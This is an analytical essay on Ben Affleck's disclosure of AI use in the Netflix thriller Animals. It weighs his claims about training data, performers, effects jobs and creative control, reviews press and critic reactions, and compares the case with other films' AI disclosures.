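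Generated performances are unlikely if Affleck kept his promises about AI tools, because even a generated close-up of an actor would go against the spirit of what he has said. He could have included several shots such as a two-second generated clip of a ringing phone in *Animals* without going against that spirit or saying anything untrue on stage.

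## Was the use ethical, as Affleck says?

Affleck used the word "ethical" at Screentime about InterPositive, not *Animals*. The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026) quotes him saying that the whole effort was "to do something ethical, to do something that did not displace people". His defense of the film relies mostly on this defense of the company, so it only works if he used the company's tools on the film, which he probably did.

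"Ethical" is too vague to check as a single claim, but Affleck has made four more specific promises. He says that he avoids models trained on other people's work, that the tools don't replace performers, that they don't displace workers, and that artists keep control of creative decisions. A studio could keep one of these promises and break another, for instance by paying for all its training footage and then laying off half its effects artists.

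Affleck's case is good on creative control, at least for the director, and fairly good on performers. It has a gap on training, which he could probably close by naming a few models. It is weakest on jobs, where much of the evidence against him comes from his own earlier statements.

Whether the use was ethical depends partly on how InterPositive designed its tools, which would be the same for any film, and partly on what the crew did on *Animals*.

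| Test | What the general design can settle | What needs an itemised account of *Animals* |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether the models behind the tools learned from copyrighted films | Whether the crew also used other companies' models |
| Performers | Whether the software can generate people or expressions | Whether it did so here, and whether the actors agreed |
| Paid work | Which jobs the company set out to make cheaper | How many artists worked on the film, and for how long |
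| Creative control | Whether a filmmaker can adjust or reject the results | Who made the decisions about each change |

### Whose work trained the model?

Affleck says he "kind of had a heart attack" when he first saw what generative AI could do. He called Matt Damon and told him they should make as many films as they could in the next few years "because we're finished". He then worried that most of the models in use were trained on the work of his peers, including people he knew. He told the Screentime audience that he was "uncomfortable with that" and thought it was "not really a viable business".

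Affleck had a commercial reason as well as a moral one to pay for training data instead of copying films, which makes his story more believable. He hoped to sell to Hollywood studios, and they would hesitate to buy a tool built from copies of their copyrighted films.

Affleck spent eight months shooting his own footage. Europa Press adds that he created the dataset with a second company so that he wouldn't have to train the AI on other people's work. There is no good reason to doubt that he shot this footage.

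The problem is the open models Affleck built on, which other developers had trained before he added his footage. A company can release a model for free even if it trained the model on films it never paid for.

Later training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. Suppose an editor uses the software to widen a shot of a man turning in a leather jacket. The open model may have learned how leather creases from millions of clips, and Affleck's footage then taught it how a particular lens would record the scene. If some of those clips came from Hollywood films, his peers' work still contributes to the result.

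Affleck told The Hollywood Reporter that he wouldn't use anything that trains on copyrighted work. Most people would take this to mean that the models he uses never trained on other people's copyrighted work, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that is true. If he means only that he didn't add any such work to the models himself, he very likely keeps his rule. When Netflix announced the purchase, it mentioned only the "proprietary dataset", not the open models.

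His sales pitch in March was more misleading on this point. The A.V. Club's *Netflix just bought the AI company Ben Affleck apparently founded* quotes him saying that a filmmaker builds the model from "your own material". That is true of the final layer, the production-specific model, but a filmmaker could easily take it to mean that the software was trained on nothing else.

How much this matters depends on the kind of open model. Some only trace outlines or estimate how far away a wall is, and few directors would feel robbed if a developer used their films to train one. Supplying a missing shot, however, takes a model that can generate video. The Ankler notes that developers often train such models on huge collections of copyrighted material, and that they have caused the loudest backlash in Hollywood.

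The ethics also depend on how Affleck treated the people who worked on his own footage. He says he filmed on a soundstage "with all the familiarities of a full production", which suggests a crew and perhaps performers. If they knew they were making training data and he paid them for it, his dataset is a good model for others. His public statements about the dataset don't cover what they were told or paid.

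The same question applies to the dailies. The producers of a film normally own its footage, so "your own material" is a fair legal description. But Robert Elswit lit and shot *Animals*, and Kerry Washington acts in it. They are Affleck's peers too. If he trained a model on their work, his own principle suggests he should have asked them first, even if their contracts didn't require it.

If Netflix published the names of the open models and what it knows about their training, outsiders could judge most of this for every film that uses the tools, without going through *Animals* shot by shot.

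### Did the AI alter or replace performers?

Affleck's main assurance is that InterPositive focused its models on filmmaking techniques "rather than performances". This is somewhat reassuring, but that focus doesn't limit what the software can do, since a model that has learned how light falls on faces can change a face.

Software replaces an actor when it generates a person to do a job that someone would otherwise have done. Altering a performance is harder to define. Lighting a man from below makes him look sinister, and cutting to a close-up makes his hesitation look important. Directors made such changes long before AI, usually without asking the actor.

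A sensible rule is that filmmakers should get an actor's permission, and pay them, when software gives them an expression, movement or line of dialogue they didn't perform. Affleck seems to agree, since he says the technology belongs with companies that won't put people in a film without consent or payment. According to The Ankler, Hollywood has already accepted that AI is coming, so the real fight is now over who licenses a likeness and who gets the money.

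*Animals* probably passes this test as far as its stars are concerned. Affleck plays the lead and can agree to any change to his own face. He can't agree on behalf of Washington or Gillian Anderson, but secretly altering their performances would be a big risk for a small gain. They would probably notice, and he presumably wants to work with well-known actors again.

There is more reason to wonder whether AI replaced extras, because Affleck promised in 2024 that it would bring savings on background actors, as The A.V. Club reported. Extras have little bargaining power, and viewers rarely look at their faces. A production that fills a rally with generated supporters has replaced people, even if it doesn't alter any named actor's performance. No evidence has emerged that the crew of *Animals* did this.

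Affleck could settle this by saying, "Every person you see in the film is real." He wouldn't have to itemise anything or draw attention to a particular shot.

### Who lost or gained paid work?

Affleck was much blunter about jobs at a CNBC conference on 13 November 2024, where he said he wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business. "They're in trouble," he said, because work that used to cost a lot was going to cost much less. He said AI would "hammer that space" and was already doing so. He added that "maybe it shouldn't take a thousand people to render something". Rendering turns digital models and effects into finished images.

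Gerry Cardinale, whose firm RedBird was reportedly InterPositive's original backer, was on stage with Affleck. Affleck filed a patent application that same month. He was predicting trouble for effects artists while building a product that could add to it.

In May 2026 Deadline reported on the business case in one of Affleck's 2024 applications, possibly that one. According to The A.V. Club's account of the story, he claimed that the technology could cut a production's visual effects budget by 50 percent, with similarly large savings on set dressing and extras.

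By then he was describing the company differently. Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix* quotes his promise in March that viewers would get "more human work" once the tools had removed the "logistical, difficult, technical stuff" from filmmaking. But many people in the film industry make their living from that work. The A.V. Club raised the same objection over *Animals* in October, pointing out that trained employees might be willing to do it "for things like money and benefits".

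The 2024 and 2026 statements don't directly contradict each other, because Affleck was talking about AI in general at the CNBC conference and about his own tools at Screentime. The figure in the patent application is a hope, so it doesn't show that any production has halved its effects budget, but it does show that cheaper effects were part of the plan. Most of the cost of effects is people's time, so it is hard to see how a film could save half the money without using much less of that time.

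The best defence is that savings lead to more films. Affleck argued this in March, saying viewers would get "more episodes of your favorite shows". If the software cut the cost of a series' effects from $10 million to $5 million, studios would have to make twice as many such series just to keep spending the same amount on effects. Even then, part of the money would go on software and computers instead of wages. Demand might eventually grow that much, since cheap digital effects have already spread from science fiction to ordinary dramas, but that wouldn't help an artist who can't find work this year.

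*Animals* could still be an exception. Affleck gave two benefits of using AI in it, and they have different consequences for workers. If AI let the crew do something otherwise out of reach, nobody lost a job, because nobody would have hired a person to do it. Europa Press reported that Netflix used the same argument in July to defend AI in 300 of its titles, which it said would otherwise have lacked key shots and sequences. If AI made existing tasks faster, someone probably worked fewer paid hours, unless the crew spent the time saved on other parts of the film.

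Affleck also claims that "more people technically are being employed" on films using AI. He told the Screentime audience that he hadn't seen anyone use AI just to "smash costs or do heinous things". He may be right about the sets he has visited, but that is a strange thing to say for someone whose patent application described a way to cut effects budgets in half.

The industry-wide employment figures that Fore put beside this claim don't show whether it is true, partly because the decade they cover included a pandemic and two long strikes. They may also miss many visual effects workers, who matter most here, because US statisticians normally count specialist post-production companies separately from film production, and a lot of effects work happens in countries such as Canada, Britain and India. A separate count of visual effects jobs for 2025 and 2026 would be much more useful, especially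 if it separated work lost to AI from work that moved abroad or disappeared because studios made fewer films.

Even on a single film, the number of people hired can be a misleading measure of how much work there is. Suppose a thriller used to need 100 effects artists for 20 weeks, or 2,000 weeks of paid work. With AI, the producers hire 105 people, including a few new technicians, but only for 10 weeks. More people have jobs on the film, but the paid work has fallen to 1,050 weeks. To back up his claim about *Animals*, Affleck would need to give the hours worked as well as the number of people.

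Hollywood's main union for technical workers hasn't taken a side. Asked about the sale of InterPositive, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), which represents camera operators, sound technicians and many other crew members, told NPR in March that it doesn't comment on mergers and acquisitions, according to Michigan Public. That reply doesn't show whether it supports or opposes the tools. Many effects artists don't belong to a union anyway.

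Govaere takes their side in his newsletter. He thinks Affleck's version of AI is the one Hollywood may accept, because it reassures actors, writers and directors while changing the expensive technical work around them. This is one commentator's argument, not a survey of effects artists, but it fits what Affleck said in 2024 better than Affleck's own recent statements do.

If the tools work as well as the application claimed, they will almost certainly displace some people. That doesn't necessarily make them unethical. Digital editing ended most of the work of cutting and splicing film negatives, and hardly anyone now thinks directors were wrong to adopt it. Cheaper effects could also let people with small budgets make films that only big studios can afford today. Affleck could reasonably argue that some artists will lose their jobs to AI but that the benefits are worth it, which is close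 to his position in 2024. But at Screentime he included not displacing people in what he meant by ethical, and the tools probably don't meet that standard.

### Who kept creative control?

Affleck has long held that AI can't do the most important parts of filmmaking. *Ben Affleck says AI can’t ‘replace human beings making films’* (Berger, 2024) reports his view that the technology lacks "taste". Affleck has tried to build InterPositive around this idea, so that filmmakers choose what to change and judge the results.

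The promise seems to hold for the director of *Animals*. Affleck directed, co-wrote and stars in the film, and Cheng reported that he told the Screentime audience Netflix gave him no notes. He seems to have had nearly complete control, so if some of the AI work in the film is bad, he can't easily blame an executive or a computer for leaving it in.

But other people on a film also make creative decisions. In its piece on the patent application, The A.V. Club complains that Affleck talks constantly about "creators" but seems to mean only people in jobs he has held himself, such as writing, directing and acting. It argues that thousands of small human judgments disappear when AI takes over skilled "below-the-line" work (crew jobs such as camera, lighting and effects).

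This is a good point, though a bit overstated, since an artist who uses AI still makes judgments. But relighting can move a decision from the cinematographer to the director. A cinematographer might leave half of an actor's face in shadow so that the audience doesn't quite trust him. Months later, the director finds the shot too gloomy and uses AI to brighten the dark side. Directors could already overrule cinematographers to some extent with colour correction, and AI lets them go much further. If Elswit helped to decide on any such changes to *Animals*, there is little to complain about.

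Affleck also says that InterPositive built "restraints" into the tools to protect creative intent. He doesn't explain in Netflix's announcement what the restraints prevent or whose intent they protect, so this claim adds little to his case.

Bela Bajaria, Netflix's chief content officer, set a stricter standard in the same announcement. She said artists should have the power to decide how their films get made, and that new tools shouldn't replace the work of "writers, directors, actors, and crews". Her mention of crews extends the standard to the people whose work Affleck once offered to make cheaper.

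*Animals* is also a poor test of whether directors are free to refuse AI tools, because Affleck invented the ones he used, advises Netflix on them and has won Oscars. If Netflix gave a first-time director an effects budget based on the assumption that AI would halve the cost, she could refuse the tools in theory but might not be able to finish her film without them.

### Does Affleck's financial interest undermine his claim?

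In October, The A.V. Club found Affleck's praise of his own AI use unsurprising, given the sale to Netflix. Affleck may also earn more if InterPositive meets its performance targets.

People had already complained in March that Affleck had kept quiet about his AI company for years. Winston (2026) writes in *Backlash against Ben Affleck for sale of his AI company to Netflix* that he spoke out against AI during that time. Earlier in 2026, for example, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he doubted AI could "write anything meaningful" or make films "from whole cloth".

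The charge of hypocrisy is weak. Someone can think that AI writes badly but is good at removing wires, and Affleck has said both fairly consistently. The secrecy is a more serious problem. When he told the CNBC audience that AI would badly hurt the effects business but not great writing, he was predicting a future in which a company like his would do well. The audience should have been told about his company so they could decide how much weight to give his opinion.

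In the patent application, according to The A.V. Club, Affleck also discussed recruiting "ambassadors" who would help make AI seem normal to directors. He fits that description fairly well himself, as a famous director who used AI on a thriller and calls the film a good example. But he discussed the AI in *Animals* only when asked and was reluctant to point to any of it, which isn't how people usually promote a product.

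None of this shows that Affleck's claims are false. Govaere, who criticizes him, says that Affleck's position doesn't make him dishonest. Affleck also knows far more about the tools than his critics do, and most of them have no inside knowledge of the production.

Affleck's financial interest is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on his word. An engineer could name the open models, the effects supervisor could say how many artists worked on the film and for how many weeks, and Elswit could say whether anyone consulted him about changes to his lighting. None of them would have to reveal which shots were altered.

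## How did the press and audiences react, and how were other films treated?

Most journalists who gave an opinion about the AI in *Animals* were against it, though many news reports only quoted Affleck. Critics also disliked the film, mainly because of its script. There is hardly any evidence of what ordinary viewers thought of the AI or how many had heard about it.

Other filmmakers have disclosed their AI use in more detail than Affleck did at Screentime. Their cases suggest that more detail changes what people complain about, but there are too few to tell whether it reduces complaints.

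### The news reports

Some reports, such as The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck says he used AI 'for lots of things' in 'Animals'* (2026), added almost no opinion. Others added a little through their choice of verb. The News International's *Ben Affleck defends decision to use AI in new movie 'Animals'* (2026) says Affleck "has confessed" to using AI. "Confessed" is a poor description, because he answered a question on stage and then called his film a good example.

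Bradley Russell of GamesRadar+ also mostly reported the quotes, though he joked about "Ben AI-ffleck" and called AI Hollywood's "unfortunate buzzword". He was wary of AI's critics as well. An artist on the *Resident Evil* series had flatly denied accusations of using AI, and Russell took this as a sign that the "witch hunt" against creators isn't always in good faith.

Jarrod Jones of The A.V. Club was much ruder. He called Affleck "really cagey" and wrote that Affleck had lobbed the subject of AI into the production "like a live grenade". The grenade comparison is a bit unfair, because Affleck was answering a question. Jones also reminded Affleck, who used to play Batman, of a comic in which Batman builds a surveillance AI and villains take it over, but the joke has little to do with post-production.

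Jones's two main complaints were Affleck's secrecy and his commercial interest. A shot-by-shot explanation of what the software did would have addressed the first but worsened the second, because Affleck would have seemed even more to be advertising a product he had sold to Netflix.

Kaiser, who wrote the Celebitchy post, objected to Affleck's casual tone. She recalled that people had seriously debated whether *The Brutalist* should lose its chance at the Oscars for using AI. She complained that, less than two years later, Affleck was "playing fast and loose" about where he had used it in a "derivative Netflix film".

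Reactions to the two films differed partly because *The Brutalist* was competing for major awards when its row began. Voters had to decide whether to honour particular performances and craft work, so it mattered to them how much of that work was human. Affleck was promoting *Animals*, a streaming thriller that critics hadn't yet reviewed.

This coverage leaves out the people with the most at stake. Jones, Kaiser and Russell quote Affleck but no guild, no visual effects artist and nobody else who worked on *Animals*. The crew's silence doesn't show whether they approved or objected. Someone who hopes to work for Affleck or Netflix again has a good reason not to criticise either of them in public.

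Affleck was his own main defender. He told The Hollywood Reporter that if viewers can see the AI in a film, "you've ruined it", according to *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI*. The critic who came closest to defending him also condemned him in the same review.

### What did critics think of the film?

*Animals* got bad reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes, 29% of 86 critics reviewed it favourably. On Metacritic, its average score from 21 critics was 33 out of 100.

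Those numbers don't show what critics thought of the film's use of AI. In *Animals review* for RogerEbert.com, Tallerico (2026) calls the film "easily Affleck's worst directorial effort", but he spends nearly all of the review on the writing. He thinks repeated rewriting removed the theme, the characters and the tension, and he mentions AI in only two sentences near the end.

Jacob Oller gave the film a C- in The A.V. Club's *Knock-off kidnapping drama Animals is High And Lowbrow*. He found the conflicts weak, the dialogue pretentious and the arguments between the married couple clichéd, all flaws a film can have without using AI.

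Several critics were also annoyed that the film doesn't credit Akira Kurosawa. His *High and Low* (1963) is about a rich man who must decide whether to pay a ransom after kidnappers take his chauffeur's son by mistake. Tallerico called the two films' setups nearly identical and couldn't understand why Kurosawa wasn't credited.

Tallerico is talking about human writers and focus groups when he calls the film "remarkably lifeless" and jokes that it went through a "Rewrite Machine", although both phrases sound like complaints about AI. Affleck says Netflix gave him no notes, so if the script is lifeless, he and his co-writers are most likely responsible.

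The scores might have been slightly better if Affleck had never mentioned AI, since at least one critic found that the news spoiled his mood. But critics gave so many other reasons for disliking the film that AI is unlikely to have lowered the scores much.

Critics' opinions of the film didn't always match their opinions of the AI. In Flickering Myth's *Movie Review*, Robert Kojder called the story "riveting" but condemned Affleck for using AI, writing that no filmmaker should embrace generative tools. He then played devil's advocate and allowed that the crew might have used it respectfully, without taking away any jobs.

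In *Animals review*, Radio Times critic Staunton (2026) gave the film four stars out of five and praised its suspense, its moral questions and Affleck's acting. He didn't mention AI, perhaps because he hadn't heard it was used or didn't think it mattered.

### Did any critics spot the AI?

A few thought so, but none of them had proof.

In *Animals Review*, SlashFilm's critic Evangelista (2026) raised the most specific suspicion. He was "99.9% sure" that AI had created several establishing shots of Los Angeles, the brief views that show where a scene takes place, but admitted that he had no confirmation.

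Tallerico also wondered whether some of the city shots were AI, because the images looked dull. He expected something better-looking from the cinematographer, Robert Elswit, who had shot two other Los Angeles films, *Nightcrawler* and *Inherent Vice*. He added that Affleck's "lots of things" remark "doesn't help".

Both reviews came out on the evening of 8 October, so the two critics probably came to this suspicion separately, and their agreement gives it some support. It is also plausible because Affleck's patent filings reportedly propose using AI for aerial photography, and a generated skyline wouldn't break any of his promises about performers.

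But both critics knew about Affleck's remarks when they wrote. Evangelista says he kept wondering, as he watched, how many of the shots came from AI. A viewer who does that will probably suspect the film's blandest images, and many films have bland views of Los Angeles. Productions also often buy city shots from stock libraries instead of filming new ones.

The Daily Beast's critic complained about the same sort of material but described it as drone footage. In *Ben Affleck Goes for Broke in Netflix Kidnapping Caper*, Schager (2026) faults Affleck for relying on "multiple mediocre drone shots" to create excitement. These may simply be uninspired shots filmed with a real drone.

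Evangelista may well be right about some of the shots, but 99.9% is far too confident. It would mean he makes only one mistake in every thousand such judgments. He can't know how often he is wrong, because filmmakers rarely tell critics which of their guesses were mistaken.

Alexander (2026), a blogger who writes in Dutch, went further. In *Animals van Ben Affleck bewijst dat AI revolutie nog niet voor morgen is*, he claims that the "AI slop", a rude term for careless AI-made content, is painfully obvious in certain scenes, but he doesn't identify any. He also suspects that AI made the film's poster, because he could barely recognise Kerry Washington in it. However, odd-looking film posters existed long before generative AI, and a poster is not evidence of how the crew made the film.

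Kojder, by contrast, wrote that what the AI had done was "untraceable," which he found more unnerving. By Affleck's standard this is a compliment, while Alexander's review, if accurate, describes a failure. Making the AI more or less visible would not have pleased both of them.

Wrong guesses can hurt people. If a drone operator did film those views of Los Angeles, two well-known critics have publicly wondered whether that person's work was computer-generated. The same goes for whoever designed the poster. The general disclosure cast suspicion on everything in the film, whereas an itemised one could have cleared people who may never have used AI.

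Disclosure wouldn't have satisfied every critic. Vincent's (2026) *‘Animals’ Movie Review* opens by calling the embrace of AI in mainstream cinema the medium's "most depressing sight" and says the technology is "built on theft". Alexander similarly compares the uncredited borrowing from Kurosawa to what AI does every day with the work of visual artists.

A list of the shots that used AI wouldn't satisfy people who object to how developers train AI models. Naming the open models behind Affleck's tools might help, though not with people who oppose all generative AI in film.

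### What did viewers think?

Some critics guessed at what viewers would notice. Evangelista was sure that most people half-watching *Animals* while using a gambling app wouldn't notice the AI. This sounds believable, but it is one critic's guess, and it insults those viewers.

Angry posts and comments would be weak evidence too. People who care a lot about AI are more likely to write about it than people who watched the film and thought it was fine. There could be a few hundred furious comments even if nearly all viewers were indifferent.

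Viewer scores have the same problem, and they also combine everything a person liked or disliked about a film into one number. Someone might give *Animals* one star because of the AI, the shouting, the ending or a long-standing dislike of Ben Affleck.

Netflix publishes weekly viewing figures for its most popular films, but these measure how much people watched, not what they thought. Netflix calculates a film's "views" by dividing the total hours watched by its running time. If 10 million people each watched half of the 108-minute *Animals* and gave up, that would be 9 million hours, or 5 million views. Netflix would report the same number if 5 million people had watched the whole film and loved it.

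Viewing figures wouldn't show whether audiences accept the use of AI. Many viewers probably watched without knowing about it, and low viewership could come from bad reviews or a familiar plot rather than a boycott.

To measure how the AI use affected audiences, a researcher would need to know which viewers had heard about it before they decided whether to watch. Without that information, there is no support for claiming either that audiences didn't care or that they were outraged.

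### *The Brutalist*

*The Brutalist* is a drama about a Hungarian architect who moves to the United States after the Second World War. In January 2025, a few weeks after it opened in American cinemas, its editor, Dávid Jancsó, talked to the trade publication RedShark News about the film's use of AI.

Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones speak some Hungarian in the film, and a few of the sounds are hard for English speakers to pronounce. Jancsó said the filmmakers used software from Respeecher to correct them. He is a native speaker and recorded some of the sounds himself, which the software blended into the actors' voices. He also talked about using generative AI for some architectural images near the end of the film.

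He argued in the same interview that the industry should be able to discuss AI openly. In response, people asked whether Brody still deserved an acting award, and whether AI had generated the buildings in a film about an architect's genius. That reaction probably encouraged few other editors to speak openly about AI.

The director, Brady Corbet, responded that the actors had worked for months with a dialect coach, that the software had changed only certain vowels and letters in the Hungarian dialogue, and that nobody had altered the English. He denied that the production designer, Judy Becker, and her team had used AI to create or alter any buildings. He also said that the editors had made pictures for a video in the background of one shot, and that these pictures were meant to look like bad computer graphics from around 1980. He did not make clear whether the editors had used AI to make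 them.

The film still received ten Oscar nominations and won three, including best actor for Brody, though the row may have cost it votes in other categories.

Without Jancsó's interview, hardly anyone would have known there was anything to criticise. But the details also helped contain the criticism, because Corbet could point out that the English dialogue was untouched, which is a much better defence than asking the public to trust him. The argument about the images was messier because Jancsó and Corbet seemed to give different accounts of them.

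### *El Eternauta*, Danny Boyle and Andy Serkis

*El Eternauta* is an Argentine science fiction series that Netflix released on 30 April 2025. On 17 July, Ted Sarandos, one of Netflix's two chief executives, told investors that its makers had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said they had finished the sequence ten times faster than they could have with traditional visual effects tools, and that it would otherwise have been too expensive for the series.

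This is close to an itemised disclosure, since anyone who has seen the series can find the scene. By then, the series had been out for 11 weeks, and Netflix had not drawn attention to the AI.

Sarandos presented the sequence as a success, but critics could also use his numbers to support their case. If effects work takes a tenth of the time, it is natural to ask what happens to the people who were paid for the other nine-tenths. Sarandos answered that the scene wouldn't have existed without AI. That is a decent reply for this series, but less convincing for a production that could have afforded to hire the artists.

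The other two examples are more recent and much less detailed. GamesRadar+ listed both alongside its report on Affleck. Danny Boyle, who directed *28 Days Later*, had disclosed "about 30 seconds" of AI in his upcoming Netflix film. Andy Serkis had said AI was responsible for "some of the de-aging" (making actors look younger) in his Lord of the Rings film *The Hunt for Gollum*.

Boyle said how much AI was used but not what it was used for. Thirty seconds is only about 0.4% of a two-hour film, but it could cover one long view of a landscape or fifteen two-second close-ups of an actor's face, and most people would care about the difference. Serkis said that AI changed faces, which is a sensitive use, but his word "some" could mean one shot or a hundred.

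Affleck gave neither an amount nor a task at Screentime. He gave only a stage of production, which is less informative than either.

| Production | Who disclosed the AI, and when | How much detail | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Brutalist* | Its editor, in January 2025, after the release | The software, the language and the actors, plus some images that the director later disputed | A row during the Oscar season, then three Oscars |
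| *El Eternauta* | Netflix's co-chief executive, in July 2025, 11 weeks after the release | One scene, with the time saved and the reason | Wide press attention and renewed worry about effects jobs |
| Danny Boyle's Netflix film | Boyle, by 1 October 2026, before the release | A rough length, "about 30 seconds" | A headline in which he "admits" it |
| *The Hunt for Gollum* | Serkis, by 1 October 2026, before the release | One task, "some of the de-aging" | A headline reporting his remark |
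| *Animals* | Affleck, on 30 September 2026, nine days before the release | A stage, "mostly in post-production" | Jokes about secrecy, and critics guessing at shots |

### Does giving details calm criticism or feed it?

Disclosing details about AI use probably invites some criticism and prevents some. Critics of *The Brutalist* attacked the specific uses they knew about, Brody's accent and the architectural images. Critics of *Animals* had no such details, so they attacked the secrecy and started guessing.

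A general suspicion is harder for a filmmaker to answer than a specific criticism. Corbet could reply to a claim about Hungarian vowels, but Affleck can't answer a suspicion about every skyline in his film without disclosing where he used AI, which he was hesitant to do. But a vague complaint about caginess is less damaging to an actor than a specific complaint about his voice.

If Affleck had told the Screentime audience that the crew used AI to remove safety cables, fix the light in some night scenes and generate four views of the city, Evangelista would have learned whether he was right about the establishing shots. Kojder could not have called the AI untraceable, and Jones's joke would not have worked. But Vincent would still think the technology was built on theft, and some people would surely have posted the four city views online to mock them.

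If the uses really were that minor, disclosing the details would probably have helped Affleck, but if they included generated crowds, it would have made things much worse for him, given his promise that the tools are not about "making fake people". Vagueness is therefore a reason for suspicion, but only a weak one, because a director with nothing embarrassing to hide might still dislike explaining his methods.

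Five productions can't settle the question, partly because they differ in other ways, any of which could matter more than the amount of detail. *The Brutalist* was an awards contender, and its AI changed actors' voices. *El Eternauta* was already out when an executive disclosed its AI use to investors. Boyle's and Serkis's films weren't out when Affleck spoke, so they had no reviews to compare. Affleck had sold an AI company and then released a film that most critics disliked.

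Public attitudes may also have changed. In early 2025, AI in a prestigious film was still surprising, but by autumn 2026 Netflix had acknowledged using generative AI on about 300 titles that year. The same disclosure might cause less fuss now, or more if people have become fed up with AI.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they all made the news. A minor film could list every use of AI in its credits without attracting coverage, and another could use AI heavily and never disclose it. Both would help in judging whether disclosure benefits filmmakers, but neither is likely to appear among well-known controversies.

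The best comparison would be between reactions to one film before and after its director gave details about using AI. *Animals* almost allows this. Evangelista's and Tallerico's reviews appeared the evening before TheWrap published Chitwood's interview, which covers what Affleck used AI for, so neither critic had read it. Alexander's review came out three days after the interview but still relied on the "lots of things" answer. He seems not to have seen the interview, so his review can't show whether the details would have changed his reaction.

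## Would telling viewers spoil the film, as Affleck argues?

Giving viewers a list of a film's AI shots just before they watch it would probably distract some of them. That is a reason to wait until afterwards, but it doesn't justify keeping the list private for good, and it is an even weaker reason not to mention AI at all.

No experiment seems to have tested Affleck's argument on a feature film. The closest research uses short clips, music, adverts and film pitches, and most of it is about work made entirely by AI, whereas Affleck used AI on parts of a film he shot with actors and a crew.

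### The argument step by step

Affleck compared talking about the AI in *Animals* to a magician giving away tricks before the show. He made the comparison in a few unrehearsed sentences, so it needs some filling in. A strong version goes like this:

1. A thriller works by getting viewers to respond to invented events as if they were real.
2. Viewers who are thinking about how the crew made a shot respond less to what happens in it.
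3. Telling viewers about the AI makes them think about how the crew made the shots.
4. Nobody has a claim to know about the AI that outweighs this loss.
5. So Affleck may keep it private.

The first premise doesn't require anyone to be fooled. People watching *Animals* can feel tense about the kidnapping while knowing that no child was really taken. The second is plausible because a microphone dipping into the top of a shot can distract viewers enough that they miss the next line of dialogue.

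The third and fourth premises are weaker. The third depends on when viewers find out and how much they learn, and the fourth depends on who else has a stake in the answer.

The comparison with magic also supports Affleck's argument less than it seems to. People who buy tickets to a magic show already know that the magician will trick them, and the magician keeps only the methods secret. Similarly, filmmakers can disclose in general terms that a film uses AI without giving away any particular trick.

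Affleck could reply that the word "film" already serves this purpose, since everyone knows that films use effects. On this view, people who watch a thriller have agreed to some trickery, and AI is one more kind. But this argument depends on viewers seeing AI as just another effect, and the surveys suggest that many don't.

### Why not tell viewers afterwards?

Affleck's argument gives no reason for secrecy after the film is over. A director could put the details in the credits, on a web page or in an interview. Affleck seems to accept this, since he discussed what he used AI for in the interview that Chitwood published on release day. Many people on streaming services stop watching when the credits start, so the credits may be a poor place for the details, but a page linked from the film's listing would work.

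Studios and effects companies already publish "VFX breakdowns" as advertising, usually after a film's release. These short videos strip a finished shot back to what the camera recorded. The companies probably wouldn't publish them if they thought knowing how an effect worked ruined films.

Studios are happy to discuss a technique that makes a film look good, and some even explain it in advance. Paramount released a making-of video about Tom Cruise's motorcycle jump off a cliff in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* about seven months before the film opened. Anyone who had seen the video would be thinking about the stunt during the scene, and Paramount evidently thought that would sell tickets.

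The fourth premise has a different problem, because viewers care about more than the illusion. Hub Entertainment Research's *AI & Audiences* (2025) asked Americans which uses of AI worried them. The most common answer was unauthorised use of a person's likeness, at 61%, and 57% chose the loss of jobs. Someone with those worries wants to know whether the production asked and paid the people involved, which is a separate question from how the illusion was made.

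These replies don't all support the same policy on what to tell viewers before the film. A general disclosure doesn't reveal where AI was used, but it can make viewers suspect every shot, as it did for the critics who wondered about the views of Los Angeles. Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) similarly found that unclear AI labels on social media may cause discomfort that leads people to disengage from a post. If immersion were all that mattered, the best policy would be to disclose nothing before the film and everything afterwards. Affleck couldn't easily do that once Shaw had asked him about AI on stage.

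### Affleck's best answers

Films don't open with a notice about ordinary digital effects, such as the removal of a safety cable, and few viewers would want one. Gizbot reports that Affleck made a related point by comparing worries about AI to earlier worries about rear projection, in which actors sit in a stationary car while a projector shows moving scenery behind them.

More recently, the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used Runway's software to automate rotoscoping. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, says the film largely escaped scrutiny, perhaps because it came out in March 2022, before most people had heard of generative AI. It would be odd to demand an announcement for the same job in 2026 just because the public has become more nervous about the word "AI".

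This is a good answer for small repairs. It is much less convincing for a generated crowd, because the worry there is about the people the production didn't hire. It also implies that AI isn't special enough to mention, whereas the magic-show argument implies that mentioning it would do real harm.

As a compromise, Hannan suggests that the Motion Picture Association, which gives American films their age ratings, also rate films on their use of AI. A film that used AI only to automate repetitive tasks would get a lower rating than one that used it to generate whole images or sequences. Such a rating would have given viewers more information about the use of AI in *Animals* than Affleck did at Screentime, without revealing which shots involved it.

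Affleck's other good answer is that his admission has made people look for the AI, and he could point to the critics' guesses as the reason he was hesitant. But people also look for AI when filmmakers haven't mentioned it. Hannan describes the backlash against the upcoming film *Stop! That! Train!*. An early reviewer thought some shots looked like AI and noticed a company called Acme AI in the effects credits, and some people called for a boycott. The director, Adam Shankman, responded that the film had "ZERO shots conceived by AI".

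By 2026, a director who doesn't disclose his use of AI can't assume viewers won't suspect it. That weakens the case for secrecy, because some of the distraction exists whether or not he tells them.

### Do spoilers and revealed tricks ruin enjoyment?

Research on plot spoilers gives Affleck only mixed support. In 2011 the psychologists Jonathan Leavitt and Nicholas Christenfeld had people read short stories, some preceded by a paragraph that gave away the ending. On average, readers liked the spoiled versions slightly more. But in a 2015 experiment by Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum, spoilers made stories less enjoyable.

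Both experiments used short stories. Spoilers also differ from AI disclosures because they reveal the plot rather than how the film was made. A viewer could know how every effect in *Animals* was made without knowing whether the boy survives.

Revealed magic tricks are closer to Affleck's comparison. In one of their best-known routines, the magicians Penn and Teller perform the cups and balls with clear plastic cups, so the audience can see where the balls go. The routine shows that knowing the method doesn't always ruin a trick, but Affleck doesn't need to claim that it always does. Penn and Teller also designed the act around the reveal, and the pleasure is in watching how fast their hands are. Removing a cable from a chase scene doesn't offer viewers that kind of show.

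### What happens when viewers look for AI?

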